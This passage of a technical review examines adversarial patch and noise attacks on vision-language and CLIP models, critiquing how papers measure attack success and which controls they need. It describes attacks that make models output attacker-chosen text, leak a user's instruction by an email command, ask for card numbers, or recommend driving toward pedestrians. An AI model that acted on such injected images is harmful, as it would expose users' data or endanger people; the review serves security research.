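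The attack is limited to 70,000 queries in total. The training pool has 500 images, each with one prompt for classification, one for captioning and one for question answering, so one pass over the pool takes 1,500 queries and the limit allows fewer than 47 passes. Against LLaVA, the attack took about five hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

The next table shows the average similarity between the answers and "Unknown" on photographs from the standard MS-COCO collection. The middle column shows results for the same attack without the weight.

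| Model | Clean image | Patch without the weight | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.433 | 0.698 | 0.830 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.450 | 0.701 | 0.841 |
| Flamingo | 0.478 | 0.709 | 0.835 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.431 | 0.707 | 0.814 |

On two other image sets, the full method scored between 0.824 and 0.865. Ordinary answers about clean images already score above 0.4, so these scores are not success rates. If every answer were either exactly "Unknown" or no closer to it than an ordinary answer, Flamingo's 0.835 would correspond to a success rate of about 68%. Liu and colleagues also measured a success rate of 69% on OpenFlamingo, which suggests that this conversion is roughly right.

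They compared that 69% with 65% for CroPA, the white-box attack by Luo and colleagues that alters every pixel of one image. The patch did better on captions (51% against 34%) and worse on questions (84% against 92%). The 65% excludes questions specific to an image. Including them raises CroPA's average to the 74% reported earlier, so the patch's lead depends on which prompts are included. The patch's 69% is still a strong result for an attack that uses no gradients and applies one patch to all images.

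The comparison with the attack in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) is less informative about patches. Averaged over three models, the patch reached a similarity of 0.727 and the earlier attack reached 0.646. But the earlier attack used surrogate models, while the patch was optimised with tens of thousands of queries to the victim model itself.

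Liu and colleagues chose a square patch 64 pixels wide, which would cover 3.6% of LLaVA-1.5's 336 by 336 pixel input and 8.2% of a 224 by 224 image. A square half as wide still scored 0.744 on LLaVA, compared with 0.837 for the 64-pixel square. In their formula, the patch replaces the pixels beneath it, but the starting pattern takes values between −16/255 and 16/255, a range better suited to noise added to an image than to colours that replace part of it. They state this limit only for the starting pattern.

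More varied training data raised the score. On LLaVA, with images generated by DALL-E 3, it rose from 0.756 with 100 training images to 0.837 with 500, and from 0.733 with prompts for one task to 0.837 with prompts for all three. The score also depended on the target, reaching 0.852 for "A photo of a cat" but only 0.716 for "I hate people".

The patch is universal across prompts and, within one dataset, across images. Its position in the frame is fixed because the optimisation never averages over positions. When Liu and colleagues applied random rotations as a defence, the score on LLaVA fell only from 0.837 to 0.787. Changing the dataset lowered the score more. A patch optimised for LLaVA on MS-COCO scored 0.830 there, but 0.624 on the DALL-E 3 pictures and 0.587 on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. Patches kept more of their effect on a different model with the same kind of images,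 scoring between 0.673 and 0.737.

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss across datasets to differences between the images, but that can hardly be the whole explanation, because the photographs in VQAv2 come from MS-COCO. The patch may instead have overfitted to its 500 training images, which a larger pool or random patch positions might have prevented.

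## What counts as a successful attack

Most papers summarise an attack by its attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = number of successful trials / number of trials that count

Researchers choose both what makes a trial successful and which trials count. In *InfraPatch*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed patches to make models adapted to infrared images report a giraffe. For the CLIP-type models, they counted only images that the model had labelled correctly without a patch. With CLIP ViT-L/14, this left 165 of 300 images, and the patches succeeded on 157 of them, or 95%. Those 157 are 52% of all 300 images. Excluding the other images is reasonable, because the patch doesn't cause errors that the model makes anyway, but the 95% applies only to images that the model already labels correctly.

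### Criteria from strict to loose

The table lists common criteria for answers in text, starting with the strictest.

| Criterion | What counts as a success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The answer is the attacker's text, word for word | Misses paraphrases |
| Replacement | The answer names the target and no longer names the original object | Misses answers that mention both |
| Target word | The target word appears anywhere in the answer | Can count "there is no cake" |
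| Judge model | A second model decides that the answer matches the target | Depends on the judge and its instructions |
| Text similarity | The answer's vector is close enough to the target's | Can count answers on a related topic |
| Fall in accuracy | The model answers wrongly more often | Counts any error, whatever the attacker wanted |
| Any change | The answer differs from the one for the clean image | Counts harmless rewording |

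The order of the middle rows is approximate, since a judge can be lenient and a similarity threshold can be high.

Bailey and colleagues require an exact sentence, and Luo and colleagues require an exact match with "unknown". For captions, *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) requires replacement, while Hu and colleagues look for the target word and also accept plurals and synonyms. Some success rates combine two criteria. In image search, *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how often the altered image is the first result for the attacker's query and how often it is among the first five, then reports the average of the two rates as its attack success rate.

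*VisInject* applies several criteria to the same answers. It attacks four open VLMs with whole-image noise of up to 16/255, using target phrases such as a request for the user's card number. It then compares 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer for the clean image and one for the altered image.

| Criterion | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording differs (text similarity below 0.85) | 66.4% |
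| Judge model finds a substantial or complete change | 46.6% |
| Judge model finds any content related to the target | 0.756% |
| Judge model finds the target phrase or a close variant in meaning | 0.287% |
| Judge model finds the target phrase, word for word or nearly so | 0.030% |

The attack's success rate is therefore 66.4% or 0.03%, depending on the criterion. The 66.4% mostly reflects the mix of models tested. BLIP-2 showed no detectable change in any of its 2,205 pairs, while the wording changed in nearly all pairs from the other three models, which supplied two thirds of the total. Many of the changes were also slight. Qwen2-VL-2B's wording changed in every pair, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2%.

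A judge model can recognise paraphrases, but researchers have to check its verdicts. *VisInject* describes its check as a calibration against a human labeller, but the labels came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models largely agreed on whether target content was present (Cohen's κ = 0.77, where 0 means no more than chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), but people might judge differently.

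Similarity scores cause a different problem because papers often report the average, which doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. Liu and colleagues report an average for their universal patch, and *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* also scores HardPatch by similarity. An average similarity of 0.6 to the target could mean that every answer scored 0.6, or that half scored 1.0 and half 0.2. With a success threshold of 0.7, the ASR would be 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

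Guo and colleagues report both measures for their driving patches, with GPT-4o as the judge. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the patches had an ASR of 15.4% and an average similarity of 0.236. Reading the similarity as a success rate of 24% would overstate the attack's success by about half. Clean images had an average similarity of 0.092 and an ASR of zero.

### Unsafe actions

For driving and robot models, the model's action matters more than its wording. Fernandez and colleagues define ASR as the share of video frames in which the model recommends the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian. The three driving models they tested did so in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. For robots, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) counts every failed task in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, as a successful attack. It adds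 a second score that gives partial credit when the patch only delays the robot. A failed task is not necessarily dangerous, since a robot that never moves also fails.

These criteria have no fixed place in the table. An unsafe recommendation can use any wording, so the criterion is looser than an exact match. However, a badly garbled description doesn't count if the action stays the same.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. On the highway, Fernandez and colleagues' patches made LeapVAD recommend the unsafe turn in 81.7% of frames, the highest rate of the three models. But LeapVAD was the least vulnerable model when judged by its scene descriptions, which stayed closest to normal, with a similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Dolphins and 0.63 for OmniDrive.

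At the crosswalk, LeapVAD mentioned a pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%. If both rates cover the same frames, it did both in at least 16.6% of them. A test that only checked whether the patch hid the pedestrian would have missed those failures.

### Why scores under different criteria don't convert

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, provide evidence that strict scores are not a fixed fraction of loose ones. They used whole-image noise to make Qwen3-VL mistake one object for another, for example a dog for a cat, and asked it four separate questions about each altered image. Their strict criterion requires the model to name the target as the main object, confirm that the target is present and deny that the original object is present.

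| Noise limit ε | Confirms the target | Meets the strict criterion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 4.0 |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 2.1 |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 1.5 |

The ratio changes with the strength of the attack, even though the model, the method and the images stay the same, so a reader can't use the ratio from one experiment to correct the score of another.

The choice of criterion can also change how attacks rank. The same study tested an attack that optimises the image so that the model writes a chosen text in reply to one question. It did better than the main method on that question but worse on the other three, and its strict success stayed near 24% even when ε rose from 4/255 to 16/255. With a third attack at 16/255, the model denied the original object in 31% of cases but named the target in only about 0.5%. This attack would have some success if any wrong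 answer counted, but almost none if the model had to name the target.

### How the question changes the score

An attack can corrupt what a model reports about one object and leave its other answers mostly intact. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, 2023) found this with whole-image noise on LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. They attacked only the image encoders, moving each image's vector away from that of its caption or of a label such as "a photo of a sheep". They measured accuracy because the attacks were untargeted.

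Cui and colleagues found that PGD noise of ε = 8/255 hurt captioning much more than question answering. They scored captioning by searching a large collection of captions for the one closest to the model's and checking whether it was a correct caption for the image. LLaVA's captioning score fell from 36.6% to 13.1% and InstructBLIP's from 37.8% to 1.9%. On VQAv2 questions, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 64.4% and InstructBLIP's from 76.1% to 56.3%.

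They attribute much of the difference to what the questions are about. After an attack on a picture of two sheep, LLaVA gave wrong answers about the sheep but could still answer questions about other parts of the scene. Across VQAv2, accuracy fell most on questions such as "what animal" or "what colour", which are usually about the main object, and least on questions beginning with words such as "is" or "can".

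Guessing may explain part of this, because a model that gets no useful information from the image can still answer about half of yes-or-no questions correctly. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether the picture contains certain objects, much stronger noise (ε = 0.2) lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy from 82.8% to 52.2%. Cui and colleagues report this as a fall of 37%, but the model had lost nearly all its advantage over guessing.

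The text can also contain the answer. On ScienceQA, where questions can often be answered without the picture, faint noise lowered LLaVA's accuracy only from 71.6% to 68.8%. In another test, Cui and colleagues added a description of the correct object to the prompt. BLIP-2 then named the main object in 98.4% of strongly altered images and 97.7% of clean ones. They suspect that the model relied on the description and ignored the image.

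A patch that reliably hides pedestrians will get a lower average score if the test also includes questions about the weather and the colour of the road. A paper that reports an attack score should therefore also give the prompts, the model's accuracy on clean images, and the accuracy the model could reach by guessing.

### The controls a patch study needs

Even with a clear criterion, a high success rate doesn't prove that the optimised pixels caused the answers. Three simpler explanations could account for the rate, and each needs its own control.

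| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same image without a patch | The model makes the error anyway |
| A blank or noise patch of the same size, in the same place | The patch covers something important or distracts the model |
| An ordinary picture or word that shows the target | The model reports what it sees on the patch |

The control without a patch gives the baseline. The baseline for Fernandez and colleagues' driving models was between 3.8% and 6.3%, so ordinary errors explain little of their attack's success. Guo and colleagues removed images that already contained the target, and their baseline was zero. The baseline matters especially when every failed robot task counts as a successful attack. If a robot fails 20% of its tasks without a patch, a patch with no effect will still appear to succeed 20% of the time.

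A blank patch is most useful as a control for untargeted attacks, where any error counts as a success. Fernandez and colleagues don't report results for one. Their patches hung on advertising panels and didn't need to cover the pedestrian or the barrier, but a large panel of unusual colours might distract a model even without optimisation.

Hu and colleagues tested plain grey patches of the same area as their optimised ones, about 5% of the image, on three models. The grey patches never made a model report a giraffe, while the optimised ones succeeded in 86% to 100% of trials. This rules out occlusion as the cause, but a grey square was unlikely to produce that particular answer anyway. Hu and colleagues add that the grey patches may still have changed the models' answers in other ways.

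A harder test of a targeted attack is to compare the patch with an ordinary picture of the target, which the controls don't include. The attack counted as successful if the two LLaVA models answered "yes" when asked whether there was a giraffe in the image, and both did so in every trial. But "yes" would be the correct answer if a patch of that size showed an ordinary giraffe. Without that control, we can't tell from the 100% rate whether the patch fooled the models or they recognised something giraffe-like on it.

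### An ordinary cake against an optimised one

The cake sticker that Iablochnikov and Rogachev tested on ViT-B/16 and other encoders is a picture control of this kind. They trained patches on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs sorted into object categories, and kept about 3,000 of some 10,000 images for testing. Each patch targeted one category, and they averaged the results over five applications to each test image. They counted a success when the model ranked the target category first (top-1) or among its first five choices (top-5).

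The table repeats the ViT-B/16 results given earlier and adds results for the same optimised patch and cake picture on two encoders not used to train the patch.

| Encoder | Optimised patch, top-1 | Ordinary cake, top-1 | Optimised patch, top-5 | Ordinary cake, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (surrogate) | 81.1% | 17.5% | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 39.4% | 17.1% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 20.7% | 15.1% | 88.7% | 88.2% |

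By the top-5 criterion, the optimised patch succeeded 88% of the time on ViT-L/14 and the ordinary cake 85%, so optimisation added only three percentage points. On SigLIP it added half a point, which could be chance with about 3,000 test images. Clean images almost never produced "cake", even among the top five, so comparing the patch only with them makes it seem to transfer extremely well.

Optimisation had a clearer effect on the top-1 results, adding 64 points on the surrogate, 22 on ViT-L/14 and 6 on SigLIP. The two criteria differ because a photograph of a piano with a cake sticker on it does contain a cake. A model that ranks "piano" first and "cake" second has classified the picture correctly, but the attack still counts as a success under the top-5 criterion. The top-1 criterion requires "cake" to rank above "piano".

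One ordinary picture is a limited control, since another picture of a cake might do better or worse. Adding text to the ordinary sticker raised its top-1 success on ViT-B/16 from 17.5% to 49.3%, while adding text to the optimised patch made almost no difference. A patch trained for "homer-simpson" had 65.3% top-1 success on ViT-L/14, but it was not compared with an ordinary picture of Homer Simpson, so we don't know how much of that transfer came from optimisation.

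Iablochnikov and Rogachev also tried to improve transfer through random cropping. During training, they repeatedly cut a random rectangle out of the patch, enlarged it to full size and added it to the patch. They wanted separate regions of the patch to be useful on their own, so that the attack would depend less on how they interact. They trained these patches on ViT-L/14 and tested them on ViT-B/16, using categories that had previously given poor results, and reported top-1 success rates.

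| Target | ViT-L/14 (surrogate), no cropping | ViT-L/14, cropping | ViT-B/16, no cropping | ViT-B/16, cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | 13.7% | 1.0% | 23.3% |
| Rainbow | 50.5% | 31.0% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Fireworks | 71.9% | 51.5% | 15.1% | 33.9% |
| Saturn | 83.9% | 76.4% | 17.7% | 35.4% |
| Galaxy | 82.6% | 80.3% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Clutter | 74.2% | 37.6% | 19.1% | 8.5% |

Cropping raised transfer for five of the six targets and lowered it for "clutter", though by the top-5 criterion it also lowered transfer slightly for "galaxy". Success on the surrogate fell for every target, from an average of 69% to 48%, while average success on ViT-B/16 rose from 13% to 23%. Iablochnikov and Rogachev describe the transfer results as several times better on average, but the largest relative gains were for "people" and "rainbow", which started near zero. These tests had no picture control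 either, so the cropped patches may have transferred better partly because they looked more like their targets.

They then tested patches trained for LLaVA-1.5-7B's image encoder on the full VLM. They applied each patch five times to each of 25 images and checked whether the target appeared in the model's answer. In their conclusion, they say that it generally did in 60% of cases. With only 25 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%, if the images are independent.

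The example answers also show how lenient this criterion is. For one image, LLaVA described a white refrigerator in a kitchen with a cake on a plate beside it. The attack counts as a success because the answer includes the target word, "cake", but it fails the replacement criterion because LLaVA still named the refrigerator.

The control for this test is unclear. According to the main text, the optimised cake patch gave the same result as the control, which would mean that optimisation added nothing to how often "cake" appeared. According to the chart's caption, the patch with a real picture of a pie scored zero, which would mean that the optimised pixels caused the whole effect. Unless the pie and the control were different pictures, these statements contradict each other, and the experiment can't show whether the patch fooled LLaVA or simply looked like a cake.

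## Why patches often score lower than pixel-wise noise on the same model

A patch attack can face three restrictions that noise made for one photograph doesn't. The attacker can change only one region of the image, may not know where in the frame that region will be, and may need one patch to work on many pictures. A single success rate combines the effects of all three. Bailey and colleagues tested whole-image noise, fixed patches and randomly placed patches on the same model, so their results show separately how much the limited region and the unknown position reduce success. Measuring the effect of having to work on any picture requires other evidence, and noise can do worse than patches under that restriction.

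### The cost of a limited region

The model was LLaVA-13B, which joins the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14 to the open language model Llama 2 13B Chat. Bailey and colleagues optimised each attack on 52,000 text instructions, using gradients from the whole model. They chose which version to test based on how well each worked on 100 further instructions. The exact-sentence attack ran for at most 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

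They designed a second attack to leak private text. The model had to answer with a command that would email the user's instruction to the attacker, and the answer counted only if it followed a fixed template and contained the whole instruction. The correct output therefore changed with each instruction, and the image had to make the model copy text that had not been used to optimise it.

The table gives the success rates of both attacks. The encoder's input is 224 by 224 pixels.

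| What the attacker may change | Share of the image | Exact sentence | Leaked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, to any colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every pixel, by up to 32/255 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Every pixel, by up to 8/255 | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| Every pixel, by up to 4/255 | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| Every pixel, by up to 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100-pixel square, fixed | 20% | 100% | 92% |
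| 80-pixel square, fixed | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| 60-pixel square, fixed | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| 40-pixel square, fixed | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 200-pixel square, random position | 80% | 99% | 36% |
| 160-pixel square, random position | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| 120-pixel square, random position | 29% | 0% | 0% |

Comparing the fixed squares with the first row shows the effect of the smaller region alone, because both attacks may use any colours and differ only in how much of the image they cover. For the exact sentence, squares down to 80 pixels matched the first row's success rate. The rate was five percentage points lower at 60 pixels, and the attack failed completely at 40. For the leak, the rate was already eight points lower at 100 pixels and 96 points lower at 60.

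The patch and noise rows differ in two ways at once, because noise covers more pixels but can change each one only slightly. The gap between them also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. On the exact sentence, the 60-pixel square and the noise with ε = 4/255 were almost equal, at 95% and 94%. On the leak, the same square reached only 4%, while the same noise reached 80%.

Bailey and colleagues think the leak is harder because the model must reproduce the template perfectly and fill it with the right text. The noise attack can adjust 150,528 colour values, while the 60-pixel square has 10,800. That may be why the square reached its limit first, but the experiment didn't test this directly. The leak rate also doesn't rise steadily with ε, so some of these runs probably fell short of the best possible attack.

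The exact-match criterion may make the thresholds look sharper than they are. Success jumped from 0% to 95% as the square patch grew from 40 to 60 pixels, and from 0% to 94% as the noise limit rose from ε = 2/255 to ε = 4/255. An answer that differs from the target sentence by one character scores the same as an ordinary answer, so the 40-pixel patch may have influenced the model without producing the whole sentence.

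All these figures are for the model that supplied the gradients. On BLIP-2, the exact-sentence attack made for LLaVA-13B never succeeded.

### The cost of a random position

Bailey and colleagues drew a new position for each randomly placed square, for every image in a training batch and again for each test. The smallest square that could produce the sentence was between 40 and 60 pixels wide when its position was fixed, and between 120 and 160 when it was random. The attacker therefore needed between 4 and 16 times the area when the position was random.

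Patches did even worse on the leak attack. A randomly placed 200-pixel square succeeded in only 36% of trials, even though it let the attacker choose the colours of 80% of the image. Noise too faint for most people to notice (ε = 4/255) succeeded in 80% of trials.

Apart from adding area, enlarging a moving square also helps by reducing the number of positions it can take. A 120-pixel square fits into the image in 11,025 positions and always covers only a central area 16 pixels wide. A 160-pixel square has 4,225 positions and always covers a central area 96 pixels wide. A 200-pixel square has only 625 positions, so it is nearly fixed.

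Movement makes patch attacks particularly difficult against vision transformers, the encoders that read an image as a fixed grid of squares. If a patch moves three pixels to the right, every grid square it covers contains a different piece of it. ViT-L/14's squares are 14 pixels wide, so a patch can line up with the grid in 14 × 14 = 196 ways. A patch that has to work anywhere must work with all of them, while a fixed patch needs to work with only one.

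The moving patches also contained legible words from the target sentence, such as "malware", "guide" and "download", and one had a downward arrow and something like the Windows logo. Bailey and colleagues found no such features in the fixed patches. They suggest that a fixed patch can exploit particular circuits in the model, while a moving one has to rely on features that the model interprets the same way wherever they appear. This fits the earlier argument that averaging over positions removes fine patterns. The moving patches also kept working under heavy added noise and strong JPEG compression.

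The model's reading of the legible words may have contributed to the effect, but the experiment had no control in which the sentence was simply printed on the square. A printed sentence alone is unlikely to make the model repeat it exactly in reply to every instruction.

Limited optimisation time may also partly explain why the moving patches did worse. They had the same 12-hour limit as the fixed ones, but their loss had to be averaged over thousands of positions. A longer run might have produced a working 120-pixel patch.

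### The cost of working on any image

Bailey and colleagues repeated the leak attack with five randomly chosen photographs as starting images and noise of up to 32/255, and it succeeded in 90% of trials on average. They computed new noise for each photograph, so this shows that the method doesn't depend on a particular choice of photograph. They didn't measure how much the success rate falls when the same noise is used on many pictures.

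*Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* comes closer, because it makes a universal patch and universal noise for the same CLIP models with nearly the same algorithm. For each of 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, the attack looks for a change that moves the photograph's vector away from the correct captions and towards the ten most similar wrong ones, then adds this change to the shared perturbation.

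The patch is 38 pixels wide, covers 2.9% of the image, and always sits in the bottom right corner. The noise comes in two versions. The first can change each colour value by up to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The second can have a Euclidean length of up to 2,000 on the same scale, so it can change some pixels a lot if it changes others less.

The next table shows how often the model ranked a correct caption first for 1,000 test photographs. Lower numbers mean a more effective attack.

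| Encoder | No attack | Noise, up to 10/255 per value | Noise, length up to 2,000 | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 82.2% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.6% | 41.0% | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.3% | 42.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% |

The patch did far more damage than either kind of noise on all three encoders. The difference was smaller when the model had to find the right photograph for a caption. Accuracy on that task was 58.8% to 64.8% without an attack, 8.2% to 13.2% with the first kind of noise, and 0.1% to 3.0% with the patch.

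The same happened on BEiT3, a larger model for matching images and text. It ranked a correct caption first for 79.0% of MS-COCO photographs without an attack, 17.7% with universal noise and 0.2% with a universal patch that covered 3% of the image. The noise was fainter on average than in the CLIP experiment because it had the same length limit of 2,000, while BEiT3's input of 384 by 384 pixels has almost three times as many colour values.

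*Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* offers clipping as a partial explanation. When the attacker adds the same noise to every photograph, some pixel values fall below 0 or rise above 255. The software clips them to that range, so the noise ends up slightly different in each photograph. For the noise limited to 10/255, this can only affect pixels with a colour value within 10 of either limit. Clipping probably explains little of a gap between 38.8% and 0.0% unless the test photographs contained a great many such pixels.

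The difference in perturbation budgets is a more likely reason. Over a mid-grey background, the patch's changes can have a Euclidean length of about 8,400, compared with at most about 3,900 for the first kind of noise and 2,000 for the second. By this measure, the patch could change the image about two to four times as much as the noise could.

The effect of noise also depends more on the photograph underneath. The encoder receives the sum of the two, so the same noise produces different input over a blue sky than over a face. A patch replaces the pixels it covers, so that area is the same in every image. On ViT-B/16, four grid squares lie entirely inside the corner patch, and their vectors are identical for every photograph when they enter the first attention layer. An attacker who needs one perturbation for all images may find this consistency more useful than the freedom to change every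 pixel.

This comparison doesn't measure how much success drops when a single patch or noise pattern has to work on many images, because it has no scores for patches or noise made separately for each image. The patch also stayed in a fixed position, so it avoided the large drop that Bailey and colleagues found when the position varied. The comparison does show that patches are not always the weaker attack.

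### How a few altered tokens affect the rest

The usual explanation is that patches score lower because they change fewer tokens directly. Noise changes every token, while the tokens outside a small patch still represent the original photograph until attention mixes in information from the patch.

In an attention layer, token i assigns a score sᵢⱼ to every token j, including itself. The layer turns the scores into weights

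wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

and computes the token's new content as the average of all the tokens' contents with these weights. The weights add up to 1, so whatever share the patch gains, the clean parts of the image lose.

Suppose that m of the n tokens belong to the patch, and that another token gives each of them a score higher by g than it gives the clean ones. The share of its attention that goes to the patch is then

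m·exp(g) / (m·exp(g) + n − m)

The next table shows this calculation for three cases. The numbers only illustrate the principle, because a real encoder has many layers, each with several sets of scores, and the scores of clean tokens differ from one another.

| Tokens in the patch | Equal scores (g = 0) | g = 2 | g = 4 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 256 | 0.4% | 3% | 18% | 61% |
| 9 of 196 | 5% | 26% | 72% | 95% |
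| 36 of 256 | 14% | 55% | 90% | 99% |

When all tokens have equal scores, a patch gets attention in proportion to its share of the tokens, so a small patch gets very little. But attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so even a single token can take up most of the attention if the attacker finds pixels that raise its score enough. Attention therefore protects a model against a patch that hasn't been optimised to attract it, but can spread the effect of one that has. This is the reason for the attention loss described earlier.

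A patch can succeed even when it directly alters only a few tokens. The corner patch on the CLIP encoders overlaps 9 of ViT-B/16's 196 tokens and 4 of ViT-B/32's 49, yet it reduced correct caption rankings almost to zero.

A CLIP-type model is easier to attack with a patch than a VLM. It compresses the picture into one vector, so the attacker only has to corrupt that vector. LLaVA passes the vectors for all the grid squares to the language model, which can still use the ones the patch has affected least. Gemma 3 weakens small patches further by averaging vectors in blocks of 16. If only one of the 16 has changed, its change shrinks to a sixteenth before it reaches the language model. A patch that covers the whole block avoids this.

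How much the part of the image outside the patch helps the model depends on the task. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, which introduced HardPatch, reports a test that blacked out squares of the image without any optimisation. The answers of BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 still scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for similarity to their answers about the intact image, where 1 means identical. The models could evidently get most of the information they needed from the rest of the image. An attacker who wants a false description of the scene has to overcome that evidence.

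Contradiction from the rest of the image was less of a problem for Bailey and colleagues' attacks, because their instructions came from a text-only collection and the model could have answered them without using the photograph. The 40-pixel square is therefore more likely to have failed because so few pixels give too little control over the language model than because the rest of the image contradicted it.

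### Does the number of tokens matter more than the area?

If touching more tokens makes an attack stronger, then perturbations of equal area should work better when they are spread out. Botocan and colleagues tested this by changing a handful of pixels, and on CLIP ViT-B/32, scattered pixels did better than a square. Even with four pixels, the scattered ones succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for a two-by-two square.

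Their other results fit the idea less well. AltCLIP uses the ViT-L/14 encoder, whose grid squares are much smaller, so 16 scattered pixels can touch 16 of its 256 tokens, while a four-by-four square usually lies within one. Scattering scored higher with four and nine pixels, at 35% and 46%, but the square scored slightly higher with 16, at almost 50%.

The experiment also included pixels joined in rows, columns and diagonals. A row of 16 pixels always crosses at least two of AltCLIP's grid squares, so it touches more tokens than most of the four-by-four squares did. Yet on this model the rows, columns and diagonals scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower than the scattered pixels and the square. As a possible explanation, Botocan and colleagues suggest that the square does better than the other joined shapes because it alters more of the information in one token, though they didn't measure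 attention. If so, an attacker with few pixels has to choose between disturbing many tokens slightly and one token severely, and neither choice is always better.

Frames make it possible to test larger areas because they run along the edge of the image and can touch many tokens with few pixels. Iablochnikov and Rogachev trained frames of different widths to make ViT-B/16 rank a chosen category first. The table compares these frames with the 64-pixel squares that the researchers had trained on the same encoder.

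| Perturbation | "cake" | "homer-simpson" |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, 1 pixel wide | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Frame, 2 pixels wide | 24.8% | 39.2% |
| Frame, 3 pixels wide | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| Frame, 4 pixels wide | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| 64-pixel square | 81.1% | 84.7% |

These results don't establish that reaching more tokens matters more than area, because the four-pixel frame isn't necessarily smaller than the 64-pixel square. Iablochnikov and Rogachev applied both to the original photographs, before resizing. On a photograph of 300 by 200 pixels, the frame contains 3,936 pixels and the square 4,096. On one of 1,200 by 800 pixels, the frame covers 1.7% of the picture and the square only 0.4%, because the frame gets longer as the photograph grows while the square stays the same size.

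The number of tokens the frame touches is also uncertain. After resizing, a complete frame would touch all 52 tokens along the edge of ViT-B/16's grid. The researchers describe their preprocessing as scaling, central alignment and normalisation. If central alignment means cropping to the centre, as CLIP's standard software does, a photograph wider than it is high loses the left and right sides of its frame. On the 300 by 200 photograph, the remaining top and bottom strips would touch 28 tokens, while the enlarged square would touch between 25 and 36 if the crop left it whole, so the frame would have no clear advantage in tokens either.

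The frame may have had an advantage because it is always at the edge of the image. The position of each square seems to have varied, since the researchers applied it to every test image five times and averaged the results. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, a patch needed at least four times the area when its position was random, so this difference alone could explain why the frame did better than the squares.

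Frames also did well before vision transformers existed. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018) made universal frames for an image classifier. A frame four pixels wide, covering less than 7% of the image, produced the attacker's label in 99.66% of cases on average. The paper compares this with two earlier universal patches, one that covered about 2% of the image and reached 74.1%, and one by Brown and colleagues that needed at least 10% of the image to reach 90%. These figures come from different experiments, and Brown and colleagues designed their patch to work at any position and angle, while the frame's position was fixed.

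*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (Alrasheedi and Zhong, 2023) compared a five-pixel frame with a 50-pixel square fixed in the top left corner, so that both were at the edge of the image. The frame succeeded in 99% of cases on one vision transformer and 99.9% on another, compared with 90% and 99% for the square. The frame also did better on five of six convolutional networks, which don't use tokens, including one where it succeeded in 95% of cases and the square in 64%. The two tied on the sixth.

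The frame's lead was at least as large on several networks without tokens, so tokens can't fully explain it. The frame may have led because it was bigger. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a five-pixel frame has 4,380 pixels and a 50-pixel square has 2,500. A proper test would fix both positions, give both the same number of pixels after resizing, and vary only how many tokens they touch. The experiments with frames don't meet these conditions, and the one with scattered pixels meets them only for 16 pixels or fewer.

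### When patches do better because the attacker sees only text

The attacks by Bailey and colleagues used gradients, which give the best direction for every pixel at once. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to find a direction by trial, and then a smaller region can be an advantage. HardPatch is an example. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* compares it with attacks that have more access:

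| Attack | What the attacker has | Reported success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Weights | 0.91 | 10 |
| Natural evolution strategies | Output scores | 0.72 | more than 1,000 |
| Whole-image noise | Text only | 0.69 | 300 |
| HardPatch | Text only | 0.81 | 150 |

HardPatch divides the image into a seven-by-seven grid of squares. It blacks out one square at a time and uses a text encoder to measure how similar the model's new answer is to its original one. It then ranks the squares by how much blacking them out changes the answer. The attack fills the top-ranked square with random noise and tries small random changes to that noise. It averages the changes that bring the answer closer to the target and moves the noise in that direction. If the answer still isn't close enough, it adds the next square, up to four squares, or 8% of the image.

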